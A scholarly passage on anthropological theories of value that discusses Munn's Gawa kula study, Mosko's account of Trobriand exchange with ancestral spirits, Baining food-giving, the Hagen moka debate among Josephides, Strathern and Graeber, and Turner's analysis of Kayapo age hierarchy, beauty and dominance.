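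An armshell becomes famous because many men have gone to great trouble to obtain it and then given it away. Graeber considers it fetishism to think that the fame comes from the shells themselves. As with money, the belief is partly true, since a man does become better known when he obtains a famous armshell.

### Qualisigns and the value template

Gawans also judged acts by qualities they could see and feel, such as whether something was heavy or light, slow or quick, dark or bright. Munn called these "qualisigns", the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for qualities that work as signs. A person who has overeaten is heavy and slow, and on Gawa this was a sign that he had kept food to himself. Shells are light and bright, and Gawans associated these qualities with beauty and fame.

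In their *Introduction* to a journal issue based on a conference in Munn's honor, Chumley and Harkness (2013) recommend that anthropologists who study the senses take a similar approach. They use the related word "qualia" for experiences of qualities such as color and texture, and of feelings such as fullness and closeness. In *Qualia and Ontology*, Chumley gives the example of someone knocking on a table. The sound is a physical event, but people have learned to treat it as a sign that the table is material. Similarly, anyone can feel heavy after a large meal, but a child on Gawa has to learn that heaviness is a sign of withdrawing from other people. In other societies, a heavy body has been a sign of prosperity.

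Gawans did not consider all heavy things bad. Graeber explains that they associated heaviness with gardens and garden food, which women owned. They also distinguished the substance inside a person's body, which comes from the mother and is the same throughout her clan, from the face, which makes each person recognizable. A man's fame was like his face because other people saw it and used it to tell him apart from others. But he needed heavy things to get light ones, since he could not feed visitors without a productive garden. Food had negative value only if he ate it himself.

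Giving food is also what Munn called a "value template", a simple act whose pattern people repeat in more ambitious ones. The giver parts with something heavy and perishable that he could have eaten, and gains a relationship with someone else. Canoe builders follow the same pattern when they turn a tree rooted in Gawan soil into a light, painted hull that leaves the island. A man who gives away an armshell also parts with something he would like to keep, and his name spreads in return. According to Graeber, Gawans repeat these distinctions every time they feed a child or a guest, usually without putting them into words. When someone presents a famous necklace in public, the people watching can see the whole pattern in miniature.

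The evidence for this is uneven. Gawans themselves connect overeating with sleep and inaction, but the parallel between a meal and the design of a canoe is an anthropologist's interpretation. That parallel is weaker evidence because anyone looking for heavy and light things can find them almost anywhere.

Graeber's comparison with Sabarl, an island in the south of the region, makes the interpretation harder to test. Important exchanges on Sabarl take place at funerals, where the father's relatives of the dead person display greenstone axes, the most valued form of wealth there, and give them to the mother's relatives, who later give food in return. The mother's relatives take the axes to a hidden place, use them to build an effigy of the dead person and ask it to produce more axes. On Gawa, food from inside the household leads to shells that everyone can admire, while on Sabarl people display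 their valuables first and then hide them. Graeber suggests that the kula mirrors how a person grows up and becomes visible to others, and that the Sabarl funeral mirrors how a person is lost in death. He may be right, but it is hard to show that his interpretation is wrong about either island, because it can explain movement in both directions.

### Eating, refusing and witchcraft

Munn called the value of an act negative when it shrinks a person's or a community's reach. Overeating is the mildest case, because its effects are brief and fall mainly on the person who overeats. A refusal does more damage. A household that turns away a visitor, or a man who holds back an armshell his partner had good reason to expect, loses the chance to extend a relationship and may also end one. The partner will probably tell others on his island, so a single refusal can close a path for years. Malinowski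 found that Trobrianders despised stinginess more than any other vice.

The worst case is witchcraft, to which Munn gave the last two chapters of her book. In Graeber's summary, Gawans imagined the witch as almost the exact opposite of a generous man. A generous man grows food, gives it away openly and becomes known to more and more people, while a witch is insatiable and drains the life from people nearby in complete secrecy. A victim who falls ill cannot garden, feed visitors or sail, so by Munn's measure the witch shrinks the victim's reach. A witch who kills ends the victim's part in the kula.

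Gawans believed that witches acted out of envy and attacked people who had risen too far above their neighbors. Graeber points out that this gave witches a contradictory place in Gawan thinking. A witch who brought down successful men defended the equality that Gawans valued, but also consumed other people to satisfy a private appetite, which Gawans saw as the most selfish thing a person could do.

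The fame of the whole community depended on restraining witches. A man who expected witches to attack him for his success had good reason to stay out of the kula. If many men stayed out, Gawans would send out fewer canoes and receive fewer visitors, and people on other islands would have less reason to talk about Gawa. Nobody had the authority to order a witch to stop, so senior men made speeches at public events to try to persuade anyone who might be a witch to give up witchcraft. If they succeeded, everyone was free to exchange and to spread his own name, and the community gained what Gawans called the "fame of Gawa". No man could have produced this fame alone, but each benefited from it when he went overseas.

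This account relies mainly on what senior men said. They were likely to have more fame than younger men, so they had the most to gain if everyone agreed that envy was evil. A man who had never held a good shell might have said that some of his elders had enough success to share. He might also have agreed with them about witches, since he would have feared witchcraft too.

Witchcraft also complicates the idea that value depends on recognition, because a witch does not want an audience. Witchcraft became important on Gawa through what other people did about it, such as blaming an illness on a witch or making a speech. Munn's negative value therefore also had a public form, but a value learner that recorded only exchanges would miss it.

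Graeber saw something similar during his fieldwork in Madagascar, where people felt their solidarity most strongly when they tried to suppress witchcraft, and thought of witches as perverting the community's egalitarian ideals. He suggested that this may happen wherever people combine egalitarianism with individualism, but left the question to later research. He also cited the anthropologist Maurice Bloch, who observed that people in many societies represent a value in ritual by dramatizing its opposite, such as decay or disorder.

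### Mosko's reanalysis: exchange with the dead

In this account, only living people help to make a man famous. Mosko argues that kula men also exchange with the spirits of the dead, and that anthropologists have overlooked these spirits because of Malinowski. Malinowski knew that Trobriand men named their ancestors in kula spells, which they recited to make canoes fast or partners generous. He concluded that the power was in the words and that the spirits only advised and helped. Mosko worked with the paramount chief and other ritual experts in Omarakana, the village where Malinowski had begun his research. They told him instead that the spirits, called *baloma*, bring about what the spell describes.

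Mosko calls the relationship sacrificial, using the Trobriand word *bwekasa*, and explains it with an ordinary family meal. The family sets out the cooked food and spends a few moments thinking about what they have received from their ancestors. Meanwhile, the spirits consume an invisible part of the food and leave traces of saliva that make it safe for the living. People in Omarakana told Mosko that they would starve on food the spirits had not treated, and that the spirits would go without if nobody made offerings. Mosko had already argued in *Rethinking Magic and Kinship From the Trobriands* that nearly all of Trobriand social life follows this pattern.

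He sees the same pattern when a man presents a shell to his partner by throwing it hard to the ground. The giver sacrifices his own connection with the shell, and this sacrifice gives his dead relatives new life in the kula. They leave their sweat on the shell and so revive it for the partner and the partner's ancestors. The spirits then carry on their own kula in Tuma, the land of the dead. After a voyage, Trobriand crews display the shells they have obtained as an offering to the spirits who sailed with them. They present the whole fleet's shells in its leader's name, so his name becomes attached to shells that other men obtained.

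If Mosko is right, the audience for a man's gifts includes the dead, and his reach extends to Tuma. His name can also last longer. In the Trobriands, a magician who uses one of the more powerful inherited spells has to recite the names of its previous owners, and when he dies his successors add his name to the list. Most of these spells belong to chiefs. Commoners mostly use spells that do not require names and have shells of lower rank, so people eventually forget their names.

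Mosko thinks this affects what happens to people after death. Malinowski reported that Trobriand spirits grow tired of Tuma and eventually return as newborn children. Mosko argues that this is true only of spirits whom the living have forgotten, while those who still receive offerings can stay forever. Kula fame would then help a man prolong his life after death. A study in the early 1970s, in which about twenty Trobrianders read Malinowski's book on the kula, gives Mosko some support. The readers objected that Malinowski had left out an important belief, that men whose names the kula preserves escape rebirth.

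Sergio Jarillo and colleagues disagreed in 2020, concluding from a survey that Trobrianders do not believe in rebirth at all. They also objected that a spirit who had returned as a child could not answer when a magician called on it. Mosko replied that magicians do not call on spirits whose names they have forgotten. This resolves the logical objection but does not explain the survey results.

Gawans could not have sought fame to avoid rebirth, because they did not believe in rebirth. They thought that the spirits of their dead stayed in Tuma permanently. Mosko writes that on the more egalitarian islands almost any adult man could achieve the immortality that Trobriand chiefs enjoy. But if every Gawan spirit stays in Tuma, a Gawan does not need fame to get there or to remain.

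Mosko's evidence on chiefs has clearer consequences for Munn's measure. A Trobriand chief and a commoner may feed their partners equally well and give away their shells equally promptly, but the chief's name will probably travel farther and last longer because he has inherited better shells and more reliable paths. Much of a gift's reach in the Trobriands depends on the giver's ancestry, so it is harder to treat that reach as his own achievement there than on an island where most men can compete.

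How much of this applies to Gawa is uncertain. Mosko worked mostly in English, with a translator when he needed one, and as an adopted member of the paramount chief's lineage. His position gave him access to knowledge that chiefs keep to themselves, but commoners might describe the spirits differently. His Omarakana informants insisted that people make similar offerings wherever they address kula spells to local spirits. Malinowski recorded that men from Dobu, on the southern side of the ring, presented their shells to ancestral spirits after a voyage, but Mosko offers no comparable observation from Gawa.

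Mosko believes that Malinowski's view of the spirits also misled economic anthropology. In *The Gift* (1925), the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss used the kula to argue that people are obliged to give, to receive and to return gifts. Mauss mentioned another obligation, to make gifts in the sight of gods and spirits so that they will be generous too, but he did not pursue it. Mosko suspects that Mauss was reluctant to undermine Malinowski, whose fieldwork he relied on, but admits this is a guess. Had Mauss included this obligation to sacrifice, anthropologists might have paid more attention to what kula men give the dead.

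In the action-centered theory, the dead can be an audience, since Graeber accepted that an audience may exist only in the actor's imagination, but they are harder to include as workers. Munn and Graeber trace an armshell's value to what human beings have done, while the experts in Omarakana credit their ancestors with part of the work. An anthropologist who calls this belief fetishism is rejecting the Trobrianders' own account of who makes a shell valuable.

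## The Baining and Mount Hagen: who makes the value of food and pigs

A Gawan couple who fed a visitor had usually grown the yams themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of the meal's value came from their gardening and how much from the visitor's gratitude. Two other cases from Papua New Guinea bear on this question. Among the Baining, the people who grew food also gave it away, but had hardly any public life in which to become famous for it. Around Mount Hagen, women did most of the work of raising pigs, while men became known for giving them away. Anthropologists have argued since the 1980s about whether these men took credit for the women's work.

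### Food and work among the Baining

The Baining grew taro, a starchy root crop, in scattered hamlets in the mountains of East New Britain. Graeber takes his account of them from Jane Fajans, who called their society a kind of "egalitarian anarchism". The Baining had no chiefs, clans, age grades, initiation societies or ceremonial exchange. Apart from households and each person's circle of relatives, they had almost no lasting groups.

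According to Fajans, the Baining believed that people differ from animals because people work. They associated work with heat and sweat, and gardening was their model for all work. A gardener turned wild land into food. Raising a child was similar, because the Baining saw newborn babies as rather wild, and adults made them fully human by feeding them until they could work too.

Being a parent therefore had more to do with providing food than with conceiving or giving birth. Fostering was so common that almost every household that cooked had at least one child to feed. Barlow (1999), reviewing Fajans's *They Make Themselves*, reports that the Baining preferred adoptive ties to biological ones, which Fajans considered a sign of how egalitarian they were. A man can feed an adopted child as well as a woman can, though only a woman can give birth.

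When a couple harvested taro, their gardening had created only potential value, in Graeber's terms, because nobody else yet had reason to think of them as good providers. They realized that value by giving some of the taro to someone else. Feeding a child brought the most prestige, since it also produced a new person who would work and feed others. But prestige had to be granted by other people, and there would soon have been nobody to grant it if adults had stopped raising children.

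The Baining also exchanged food in ways that left both sides with as much as they had started with. Two neighboring families might swap equal amounts of taro before cooking dinner. When two men met on the road, they almost always offered each other betel nut, a mild stimulant, and each chewed some of the other's. Graeber suggests these swaps helped keep society going. Members of a clan remain members even if they ignore one another for a month, but the Baining had no clans, so they had to renew their relationships from day to day.

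This explanation is plausible, but the swaps alone do not prove it, because people also exchange small things out of politeness or habit. It would be more convincing if families who stopped swapping taro also stopped helping each other or looking after each other's children.

The Baining's masked dances are harder to fit into an account based on work and food. According to the publisher's summary of Fajans's *They Make Themselves*, the Baining held beautiful masked dance festivals, which they called play and said had no symbolic meaning. Barlow suspects that the dances nevertheless dealt with the boundary between the social and the natural, and that explaining them would have spoiled them. If value is the importance of actions, a performance that took so much effort should have had some value for the Baining, even though they did not count it as work.

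Graeber finds little among the Baining that he would call fetishism or exploitation, probably because they had so little hierarchy. The families who grew the taro also gave it away, so there was little room for one person to gain prestige from another's gardening. There was much more room to gain prestige from other people's work around Mount Hagen.

### Pigs and names around Mount Hagen

The Melpa-speaking people around Mount Hagen, in the Western Highlands, held ceremonies called moka, in which clans gathered to give one another pigs and large heaps of food. These gifts repaid earlier ones and created new debts. Graeber describes the ceremonies as splendid occasions, with feasts, dances, speeches and gorgeous costumes. A man who gave well acquired "a name", meaning public prestige.

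In *The Gender of the Gift*, Marilyn Strathern describes the work that came before a moka. Men cleared and fenced the gardens, and women planted and harvested them and fed the pigs. Husbands and wives said they "looked after" each other. But only the husband could give a pig away in a moka and win a name by doing so. His wife might share in his prestige, and she could expect pork or other pigs later.

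In 1981, Strathern talked to a family preparing for a moka. The son explained that he and his father had collected money from several female relatives. He said the women were just helping, and only the two men's names would go into the moka. But his mother told Strathern that some of the pigs were hers because she had tended them, and that she would contribute them separately from her husband's, in the name of one of her younger sons.

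### Josephides: gifts seem to come from gifts

In *Suppressed and overt antagonism* (1982), the anthropologist Lisette Josephides argued that earlier accounts of moka had taken too much of what men said about it at face value. She had first written the work as a diploma dissertation in London in 1978. Strathern quotes it at length before answering it.

A simplified example illustrates Josephides's argument. A man gives away a pig that his wife has raised. A year or two later he receives another in return, which his wife feeds until he gives it away too. After several rounds, he can trace almost every pig in the yard to one of his own exchanges. His wife has fed all of them every day, but tracing the pigs through his exchanges leaves out her work. Gifts then seem to produce more gifts, much as the price of gold seems to rise without anyone buying it.

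Josephides also did fieldwork among the Kewa, who live south of Hagen, and wrote that there "transaction upon transaction creates a smokescreen" that hides a woman's labor. A Kewa wife could enjoy what her husband received in return for the pigs as long as she stayed with him. If she left and married someone else, she lost whatever she had put into the pigs.

Josephides thought that some men lost out as well as women. A man with several wives and large gardens could raise more pigs than his neighbor, but Hageners attributed his success to his skill in exchange. The men in a moka appeared to meet as equals, which concealed how unequally they had started. Men's power over women was openly visible, but the ceremony hid how much a man's prestige depended on other people's work.

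She thought that reducing moka to its material effects would caricature it, because the activity that concealed the work was itself part of the economy. She therefore did not dismiss the ceremony as disguised exploitation.

### Strathern: who says that people own what they make?

Strathern agreed that Hagen wives helped their husbands win names but won none themselves. In *Response*, her reply to reviewers of her book, Strathern (1992) was puzzled that one of them thought she had denied male domination. She disagreed with Josephides about what kind of domination it was.

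Strathern argued that to say men appropriated women's labor is to assume that the labor and its products belonged to the women to begin with. Many Western readers find this obvious because they think a person owns herself, and therefore her capacity to work and whatever she makes, unless she sells it. In Strathern's view, even the Marxist objection to an employer taking what a worker has made depends on the worker having been its rightful owner. She did not think that Hageners made this assumption.

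A Hagen pig had too many sources for any one person to own it in this way. The husband cleared his clan's land, and the wife planted it with the food the pig ate. The couple's dealings with other relatives also contributed to the pig. Husband and wife could both say that they had produced it, but neither could claim to have done so alone.

Strathern also explained that Hageners saw work as evidence of a person's mind, especially of commitment to someone else. A husband could see from a fat pig that his wife cared about their marriage, and they quarreled when he failed to see it. He could try to persuade her to do more, but he could not take over her intentions. Strathern therefore doubted that "labor", meaning something one person can extract from another, was the right word for a Hagen wife's work.

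Strathern did not think that Hageners hid women's work, either. Everyone acknowledged that women fed the pigs, and husband and wife both ate pork when the husband finally killed the animals he had received in return. During a moka, men put the whole household out of sight, including their own work in the gardens. Strathern compared this to an eclipse, in which one thing covers another but leaves it partly visible. In public, a man's name seemed to come only from his dealings with other men.

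In Strathern's reading, the mother who spoke to her in 1981 said that her work had been for her son to make a point against her husband, not to claim that she owned the pigs. But Strathern admitted that the way Hagen women treated their crops was awkward for her argument. While the crops were in the ground, women claimed complete control over them and kept even their husbands away, although the men had cleared the land. So Hageners did sometimes give control of something to the person who had tended it. Strathern replied that this claim lasted only until the harvest, when the husband regained his right to a share. She added that anyone who thinks men exploited women by controlling the pigs would have to say that women exploited men by controlling the crops.

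Strathern located men's domination in their ability to appeal to a collective cause. A husband who wanted to take a pig could override his wife's wishes by appealing to the affairs of his clan, or of men in general. His wife might scream her objections, but she had no such cause to appeal to. In her reply to reviewers, Strathern quoted her book's description of a man who has an advantage in a small personal encounter "because of the men at his back".

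### Graeber: women also make the stage

Graeber accepted some of this criticism. He wrote that Marxists who talk only about "labor" are open to it because not every society has such a category. His reply does not depend on who owned the pigs.

Graeber argued that when a Melpa woman fed her pigs, she fattened the animals, showed her commitment to her husband, and also helped to maintain a division between the household, where women raised pigs, and the public ground, where men exchanged them. That division included ideas about what a man, a woman and a family were, and about why giving away a pig should make a man's reputation. People maintained these ideas by acting on them every day. Women's work therefore helped to produce the public sphere in which men won their reputations, although women were largely excluded from it. Graeber thought this was enough to justify talking about exploitation.

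It also gave him an answer to the comparison with crops. He objected that Strathern looked at particular objects and transactions one at a time, when pigs and crops had value only in relation to each other, as parts of a larger whole. This is a good objection, because comparing who controlled what leaves out the names that men were competing for. A woman who kept her husband out of the garden controlled some food until she harvested it, while a man who gave away a pig could make his name known to other clans.

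The two also disagreed about value itself. Strathern wrote that people in this part of the world compare a thing with its source, meaning the relationships it came from. For example, at a New Guinea market where women barter fish for taro, two lots of fish may look identical, but the women treat them as different because they come from different people. Graeber replied that this explains how the lots differ but not why a woman would want one more than the other. He had made the same objection to Saussure's theory. He also thought Strathern gave recognition too large a role, since for her a thing had value only in someone else's eyes. In his view, recognition acknowledges what people's actions have already made possible.

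Strathern explained in *Response*, however, that she had tried to imagine what an analysis of social life would look like if it started from Melanesian assumptions, and that her "gift economy" was a deliberate simplification. This was a different project from a general theory of value. Graeber knew this, and was frustrated that she left others to work out what followed for the rest of the world.

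His argument shows that women helped to make moka possible, but he needs a further premise to show that men exploited them. He might say that people who help to create an institution should be able to win recognition in it. Strathern could then ask where he got this principle, just as she asked Josephides about ownership. Graeber suggested that she would eventually have to claim that no Melanesian could imagine choosing freely whom to work for. Her own evidence makes that unlikely, since Hagen women complained to her that they too would like to travel around all day visiting people. They could evidently imagine a different life, and they asked for a wider social life rather than ownership of the pigs.

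### Exchange and circulation

Graeber reports Fajans's argument, from a 1993 essay, that people can fetishize actions as well as objects. She thought anthropologists who wrote about ceremonies such as moka often made this mistake. Someone who watches a man give away twenty pigs may conclude that the giving creates his name, much as someone who sees a famous armshell may think that fame comes from the shell.

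To avoid this, Fajans distinguished exchange, the transfer of property, from circulation, the passing on of a valued quality. If a man hides an heirloom shell but lets others know he has it, his reputation circulates even though he has exchanged nothing.

In a moka, the pig goes to one man, while the giver's name spreads among everyone who watches the ceremony or hears about it later. Fajans's distinction lets us restate Josephides's complaint without assuming that the wife owned the pig. Her work went into raising it, but when her husband gave it to another clan, only his name spread. Strathern could accept this description, though she would probably still reject the word "exploitation".

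Graeber thought the giver's reputation had some basis, because giving is also a creative act and a man who did it well formed new relationships. But people gave the ceremony too much credit. This was especially likely because such ceremonies often resemble a small model of the whole system that produces them, which makes it easy to mistake the model for the source.

### What would count as evidence

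All three agreed that women fed the pigs and that men gave them away and gained the renown. Another description of a moka would therefore do little to settle their disagreement, but other kinds of evidence could.

A researcher could test Josephides's claim about inequality among men by recording how many wives and how much garden land each man had, and comparing this with his success in moka. If the men with the most wives and land nearly always won the biggest names, while their neighbors praised only their skill, Josephides would have a strong case. If men with few wives often did just as well, Hageners were probably right to talk about skill.

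Josephides's disagreement with Strathern depends more on what women said when they objected. A wife who said "I fed this pig, so it is mine" would support Josephides, while one who said "I raised it for my brother's family" would support Strathern. The mother in 1981 partly supports both, since she called the pigs her own but put them into the moka for her son. One conversation cannot settle the question, and accounts of such quarrels from many households would be more useful.

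Comparisons with other Highland peoples could also help. The anthropologist Daryl Feil reported that among the Tombema Enga, husbands and wives were partners in ceremonial exchange and both could gain prestige from it. He believed that Hagen women had lost a similar position when shells became more prestigious than pigs, because women did not produce shells. If accounts from before and after this change supported him, they would suggest that people who make the most valued things are more likely to be recognized. Strathern considered this history mostly irrelevant. She also noticed that Feil defended Enga women's position by calling the pigs their inalienable property, which brought back the idea of ownership she was trying to avoid.

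Feil's comparison also raises a difficulty for Graeber. Enga women raised pigs too, but they shared in the prestige. Raising pigs cannot by itself explain why only men won names in Hagen, so Graeber would need to identify what else differed between the two places.

The most useful comparison for Graeber's argument may be with the Duna, who live farther west. The anthropologist Nicholas Modjeska found that Duna women had an equal right to eat the pigs but no say in where the animals went. He argued that men could give back everything the women had produced without changing this, because women would still be working within relationships that men had created by exchanging pigs. Like Graeber, he thought the problem went beyond who got the pork. But he called these relationships "a world they never made", whereas Graeber held that women had done much of the work of making it. One way to test the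 two views would be to look at cases where wives refused to feed pigs for an exchange they opposed. If the men had to cancel the exchange or change its terms, women did more to make that world than Modjeska allowed.

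## The Kayapo: beauty, dominance and the work of raising people

Around Mount Hagen, women raised pigs and men became known for giving them away. Among the Kayapo of central Brazil, older people also owed much of their prestige to other people's work, but that work was mainly raising children. Terence Turner began fieldwork with the Kayapo in 1962 and kept returning for more than fifty years. He argued that senior Kayapo gained a surplus from younger couples, much as an employer gains one from workers, although this surplus was respect and influence rather than goods.

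### A village around a plaza

The Kayapo, who call themselves Mebengokre, live in and around the Xingu River valley. In *The Fire of the Jaguar*, a collection that Jane Fajans edited after his death, Turner (2017) describes villages of 150 to 400 people, with houses in a ring around an open plaza. The men's house, where the men met and the older boys slept, stood in the middle of the plaza. An older village would have had two, one for each half of the community. Graeber writes that a proper village could have hundreds of houses, but a village of the size Turner gives must have had far fewer, because each house held an extended family.

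A woman lived all her life in the house where she was born, while a man moved twice. When he was about eight, an unrelated "substitute father" took him to live in the men's house, while his real father and other relatives mourned loudly "for dead fathers". In his mid-teens he went through an initiation that included a symbolic marriage. He kept sleeping in the men's house until he fathered a child, then moved in with the child's mother and her parents.

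He now belonged to the age grade that the Kayapo called "fathers". At first he was one of the fathers of few children and was expected to listen. Later he joined the fathers of many children, the men who led debates and ceremonies. Girls passed through a similar series of grades with the help of substitute mothers, but without leaving home.

Turner explained the substitute father as a way to help a boy separate from his own father. A husband's place in his wife's house depended on his being a father, so one might expect fathers and sons to be very close, and a son who was too attached would find it hard to leave for the men's house and, later, for his wife's house. By mourning the tie in public when the boy was eight, the family made the separation easier before it could lead to a quarrel.

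A new husband did not look directly at his wife's parents or speak to them unless they spoke first, and he did whatever work they asked of him. The Kayapo called the proper attitude *pia'àm*, or shame, and used the same word for the timidity of young wild animals that hunters brought home as pets. Both sides relaxed as the years passed and his children, who were his in-laws' own kin, grew up in the house. By the time his daughters were old enough to marry, he was ready to take his father-in-law's place.

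### People as the main product

Marxist anthropologists usually began by asking how a society produced its food and tools. According to Graeber, Turner objected that people in societies without a state spend less time on subsistence than on shaping one another. Such shaping includes looking after small children, but also everything people do throughout their lives to teach and learn new roles, such as initiate, husband or grandmother.

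In *The Beautiful and the Common*, Turner (2003) treats people and their family relationships as the main product of Kayapo society. Gardening and hunting were necessary, but he saw them as part of producing people rather than as a separate economy. A man who brought home a tapir was feeding his children and showing his parents-in-law that he was a satisfactory husband.

If people are the product, Turner needs a way to measure the work that goes into them. Marx measured work by the time a job takes at the normal pace. The Kayapo divided life into standard stages, rather than counting hours of childcare, and marked the passage from one stage to the next with public ceremonies. Turner calls these stages units of "socially necessary production time". The most important unit for his argument is the domestic cycle, the time in which a couple form a family, raise children and see them marry. A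 grandfather embodies more of this time than a new husband, because people have spent longer making him what he is.

This unit is much less exact than an hour. Graeber writes that one cycle produces a marriageable adult and another the head of an extended family, but in a note he counts two cycles for young adults and three for elders. Elders rank higher on either count, but the unit can't show by how much.

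### Where the surplus arises

An invented family illustrates the argument. A young man moves into his wife's house when their daughter is born. For about eighteen years the couple feed the girl, paint her body, teach her and correct her, while deferring to the wife's parents. At the end of this cycle the girl is an adult who can raise children herself, and the couple have done most of the work of producing her.

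The daughter then has a child, and the child's father moves in. The daughter and her husband take over the daily work of feeding and teaching. Their work also makes her parents grandparents, parents-in-law and heads of an extended family. Her parents didn't have to raise another set of children to reach this position. The surplus in Turner's theory is the extra standing that the young couple's work creates for her parents.

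The young couple might have kept more of that standing for themselves if they could have moved out. Several times, Turner saw chiefs refuse to let a young man take his wife out of her mother's house to live separately or in another village. Parents who kept their daughter at home also kept her husband there, since he had to join her to live with his family. In Turner's terms, the parents controlled both the house and the daughter as means of production.

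Graeber adds that elders received the surplus as a group. A man with no daughters could never head an extended family, but he still rose through the age grades as younger people married and had children, and he could become an important speaker. This makes the theory more realistic but weakens the comparison with an employer, who gains from particular workers, because it is hard to say whose work raised his status.

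The anthropologist Peter Rivière had argued that Amazonian elders controlled younger people to get their labor for producing food and other necessities. Turner replied that the Kayapo produced no material surplus that would justify such control. Elders instead gained the right to speak freely, to lead and to receive deference, and he thought these rewards could "make even growing old seem worthwhile".

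Turner called this exploitation, but he acknowledged that it differed from a class system in an important way: Kayapo sons-in-law normally became fathers-in-law, whereas factory workers do not normally become factory owners. He called the arrangement a "revolving hierarchy". A critic might question whether it was exploitation, since most men who deferred to their in-laws at twenty received deference themselves at forty-five, if they lived that long.

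The elders also did some of the work. In Turner's account, a child became a full social person only by receiving names from grandparents, uncles and aunts, which the parents were not allowed to give. Turner thought this division of labor was part of the problem. The Kayapo treated birth and early care as natural, and gave the prestigious part of making a person to relatives outside the immediate family. That may be right, but he did not try to work out how much of the elders' standing they had earned through this work and how much was surplus.

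Women did not change places with men in the hierarchy as they grew older. A wife could become a mother-in-law with real authority in her own house, but women did not lead in the politics of the plaza. Turner considered men's control of women the basis of the whole system. He argued that women did tasks they could interrupt to look after small children, and that the Kayapo had turned this practical fact into an idea of what women were. He also reported rituals in which groups of men had sex with selected women, sometimes by force. He heard men threaten to rape women who came near their secluded camps, although he never heard of anyone carrying out that threat.

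### Beauty, dominance and their tokens

Kayapo elders were supposed to have more of two qualities than anyone else. Graeber calls one of them dominance, and Turner calls it power in his 2003 paper. It was the authority of a father-in-law who could say what he liked while his son-in-law kept quiet. Graeber says the Kayapo had no name for it, but Turner gives several Kayapo expressions that come close, meaning, for example, "to command", "to put in order" and "to perform in the proper way".

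The other value was beauty, for which the Kayapo had a common word, *mêtch*. The word also meant complete, well made or perfect, and people used it to describe a good speech, a fine dance, an admirable character or a satisfactory agreement. They thought people generally became more beautiful as they aged, because an old person's relationships were more complete.

The best-known tokens of beauty were names. A child could receive a "beautiful" name only in a ceremony that might last two or three months, with singing and dancing every day. The parents had to feed the dancers, and the father led the hunt for the game and tortoises that everyone ate at the final feast. A boy then received the name of a grandfather or a mother's brother, and a girl the name of a grandmother or a father's sister. Fajans, who edited Turner's book, watched one of these ceremonies in 2014, where children in beads and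 feathers had to stand their ground while men dressed as jaguars advanced on them.

Many parents had too few relatives to help them with all this, so only about half the people in a village had beautiful names. The others had "common" names, which relatives could pass on without a ceremony. "Common" could also be an insult, and people said that common folk were the kind who threw a bird on the fire without plucking it.

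The same relatives could also give a child heirlooms, which the Kayapo called *nekretch*. These included feather ornaments and rights, such as the right to a certain cut of meat or to blow a whistle made from the bone of a particular bird.

An alarming incident taught Turner how seriously people took these categories. In the mid-1960s he was staying in a village of 168 people where influenza had just killed six. One evening he found the plaza deserted except for a prominent man named Krantàytch, who was in a trance and trying to load a shotgun. Turner and three other men managed to take the gun away. Afterwards, a young man beside Turner began to shake, and Turner asked whether he was going mad too. The young man was offended and said that only beautiful people went mad like that, and he was just a common one.

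His answer is good evidence that the distinction mattered to the Kayapo, since he applied it to himself during an emergency. But when Turner explained his own analysis of a myth about the origin of fire to some of his best informants, they neither agreed nor disagreed and were politely bored. Beauty is a Kayapo idea, but it was Turner who treated the domestic cycle as a measure of labor time, and he gives no sign that any Kayapo thought of it that way.

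Dominance and beauty came together in public speech. Graeber lists three kinds in order of prestige. Senior women keened, or wailed mournfully, at public events. Senior men made formal speeches about village affairs. Chiefs performed a chant called *ben*, and the Kayapo word for a chief refers to his right to perform it. A chief who chanted before the whole village showed dominance because he deferred to nobody, and beauty because he had mastered a difficult style. A young husband, after years of keeping his eyes down in his in-laws' house, could hardly have done the same.

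In terms of the action-centered theory, families produced potential value in their houses by raising people, and elders realized it in the plaza when others listened to them. Turner even said that the listeners consumed this value.

### Having, rank and proportion

Turner thought that Kayapo chants measured value, as money does. Money measures it in exact proportions, while Kayapo tokens worked in the two simpler ways that Graeber distinguishes. One was whether a person had the token at all. The Kayapo did not rank one beautiful name above another, but a naming ceremony separated the people who had these names and heirlooms from those who had none. The other was rank, which ordered the kinds of public speech.

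| Token | Who had it or performed it | How it measured value | Whether people could keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful name | About half of the village | Having or not having | Yes, and pass it on |
| Heirloom ornament or right | Those who received one from an older relative | Having or not having | Yes, and pass it on |
| Keening | Senior women | Lowest in rank | No |
| Oratory | Senior men | Middle in rank | No |
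| Chanting | Chiefs | Highest in rank | No |
| Money, for comparison | Anyone who earns or receives it | Proportion | Yes |

Turner says that people embody different proportions of their society's productive time, but the Kayapo have no token that measures these proportions. Nobody listening to a chief could work out how many years of other people's childcare had gone into his performance. The comparison with Marx therefore works better as an account of who benefits from whose work than as a way of measuring it.

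Unlike money, performances also cannot be stored. The carpenter can keep her pay for a year and spend it in another town, but a chant is over when the chief stops, and only the people in the plaza have heard it. Graeber reports Turner's conclusion that circulation and realization had to happen at the same time and place among the Kayapo, whereas they happen separately when a factory sells its goods through shops.

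This may help to explain why the hierarchy revolved. An elder could not save up his speeches and leave them to his son, who had to move to another house and start as a timid son-in-law. The Kayapo even broke a dead person's possessions, because they feared the ghost would follow the objects to whoever used them. But people could keep names and heirlooms for decades and hand them on, so these are the most likely source of any inequality that lasted from one generation to the next.

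### The missing half of the village

Kayapo say that a proper village has two halves, which anthropologists call moieties. Each has its own men's house and its own associations of men and women. The halves are alike in almost every way, although people consider one superior. Unlike moieties in some other societies, they do not determine whom people can marry. Their great achievement is to jointly hold naming ceremonies, in which the beauty of the whole performance is supposed to matter more than old allegiances.

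According to Graeber, who follows a 1987 paper by Turner, no village has had both halves since 1936. In every village, rivalries between leaders grew until one half left and founded a hostile village elsewhere. People occasionally discussed reuniting the halves, but so far they had always decided that it was too dangerous to have so many people with old grudges living in one place.

Turner concluded that beauty and dominance, which should have complemented each other, were out of balance. Dominance was much stronger in practice, and the attraction of a beautiful ceremony was never quite enough to keep rival leaders together. Graeber was more struck that people still described the complete village sixty years later. He thought it remained their idea of what Kayapo society should be and might still become.

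It is unclear, however, exactly what the villages had lost. In the early study that gives *The Fire of the Jaguar* its title, Turner writes that villages now have a single men's house, "which is used by both moieties". That would mean the second men's house had gone but both moieties, or halves of the village, remained. A possible explanation is Graeber's remark that Turner usually described villages as the Kayapo did, with two halves, whether or not they actually had both.

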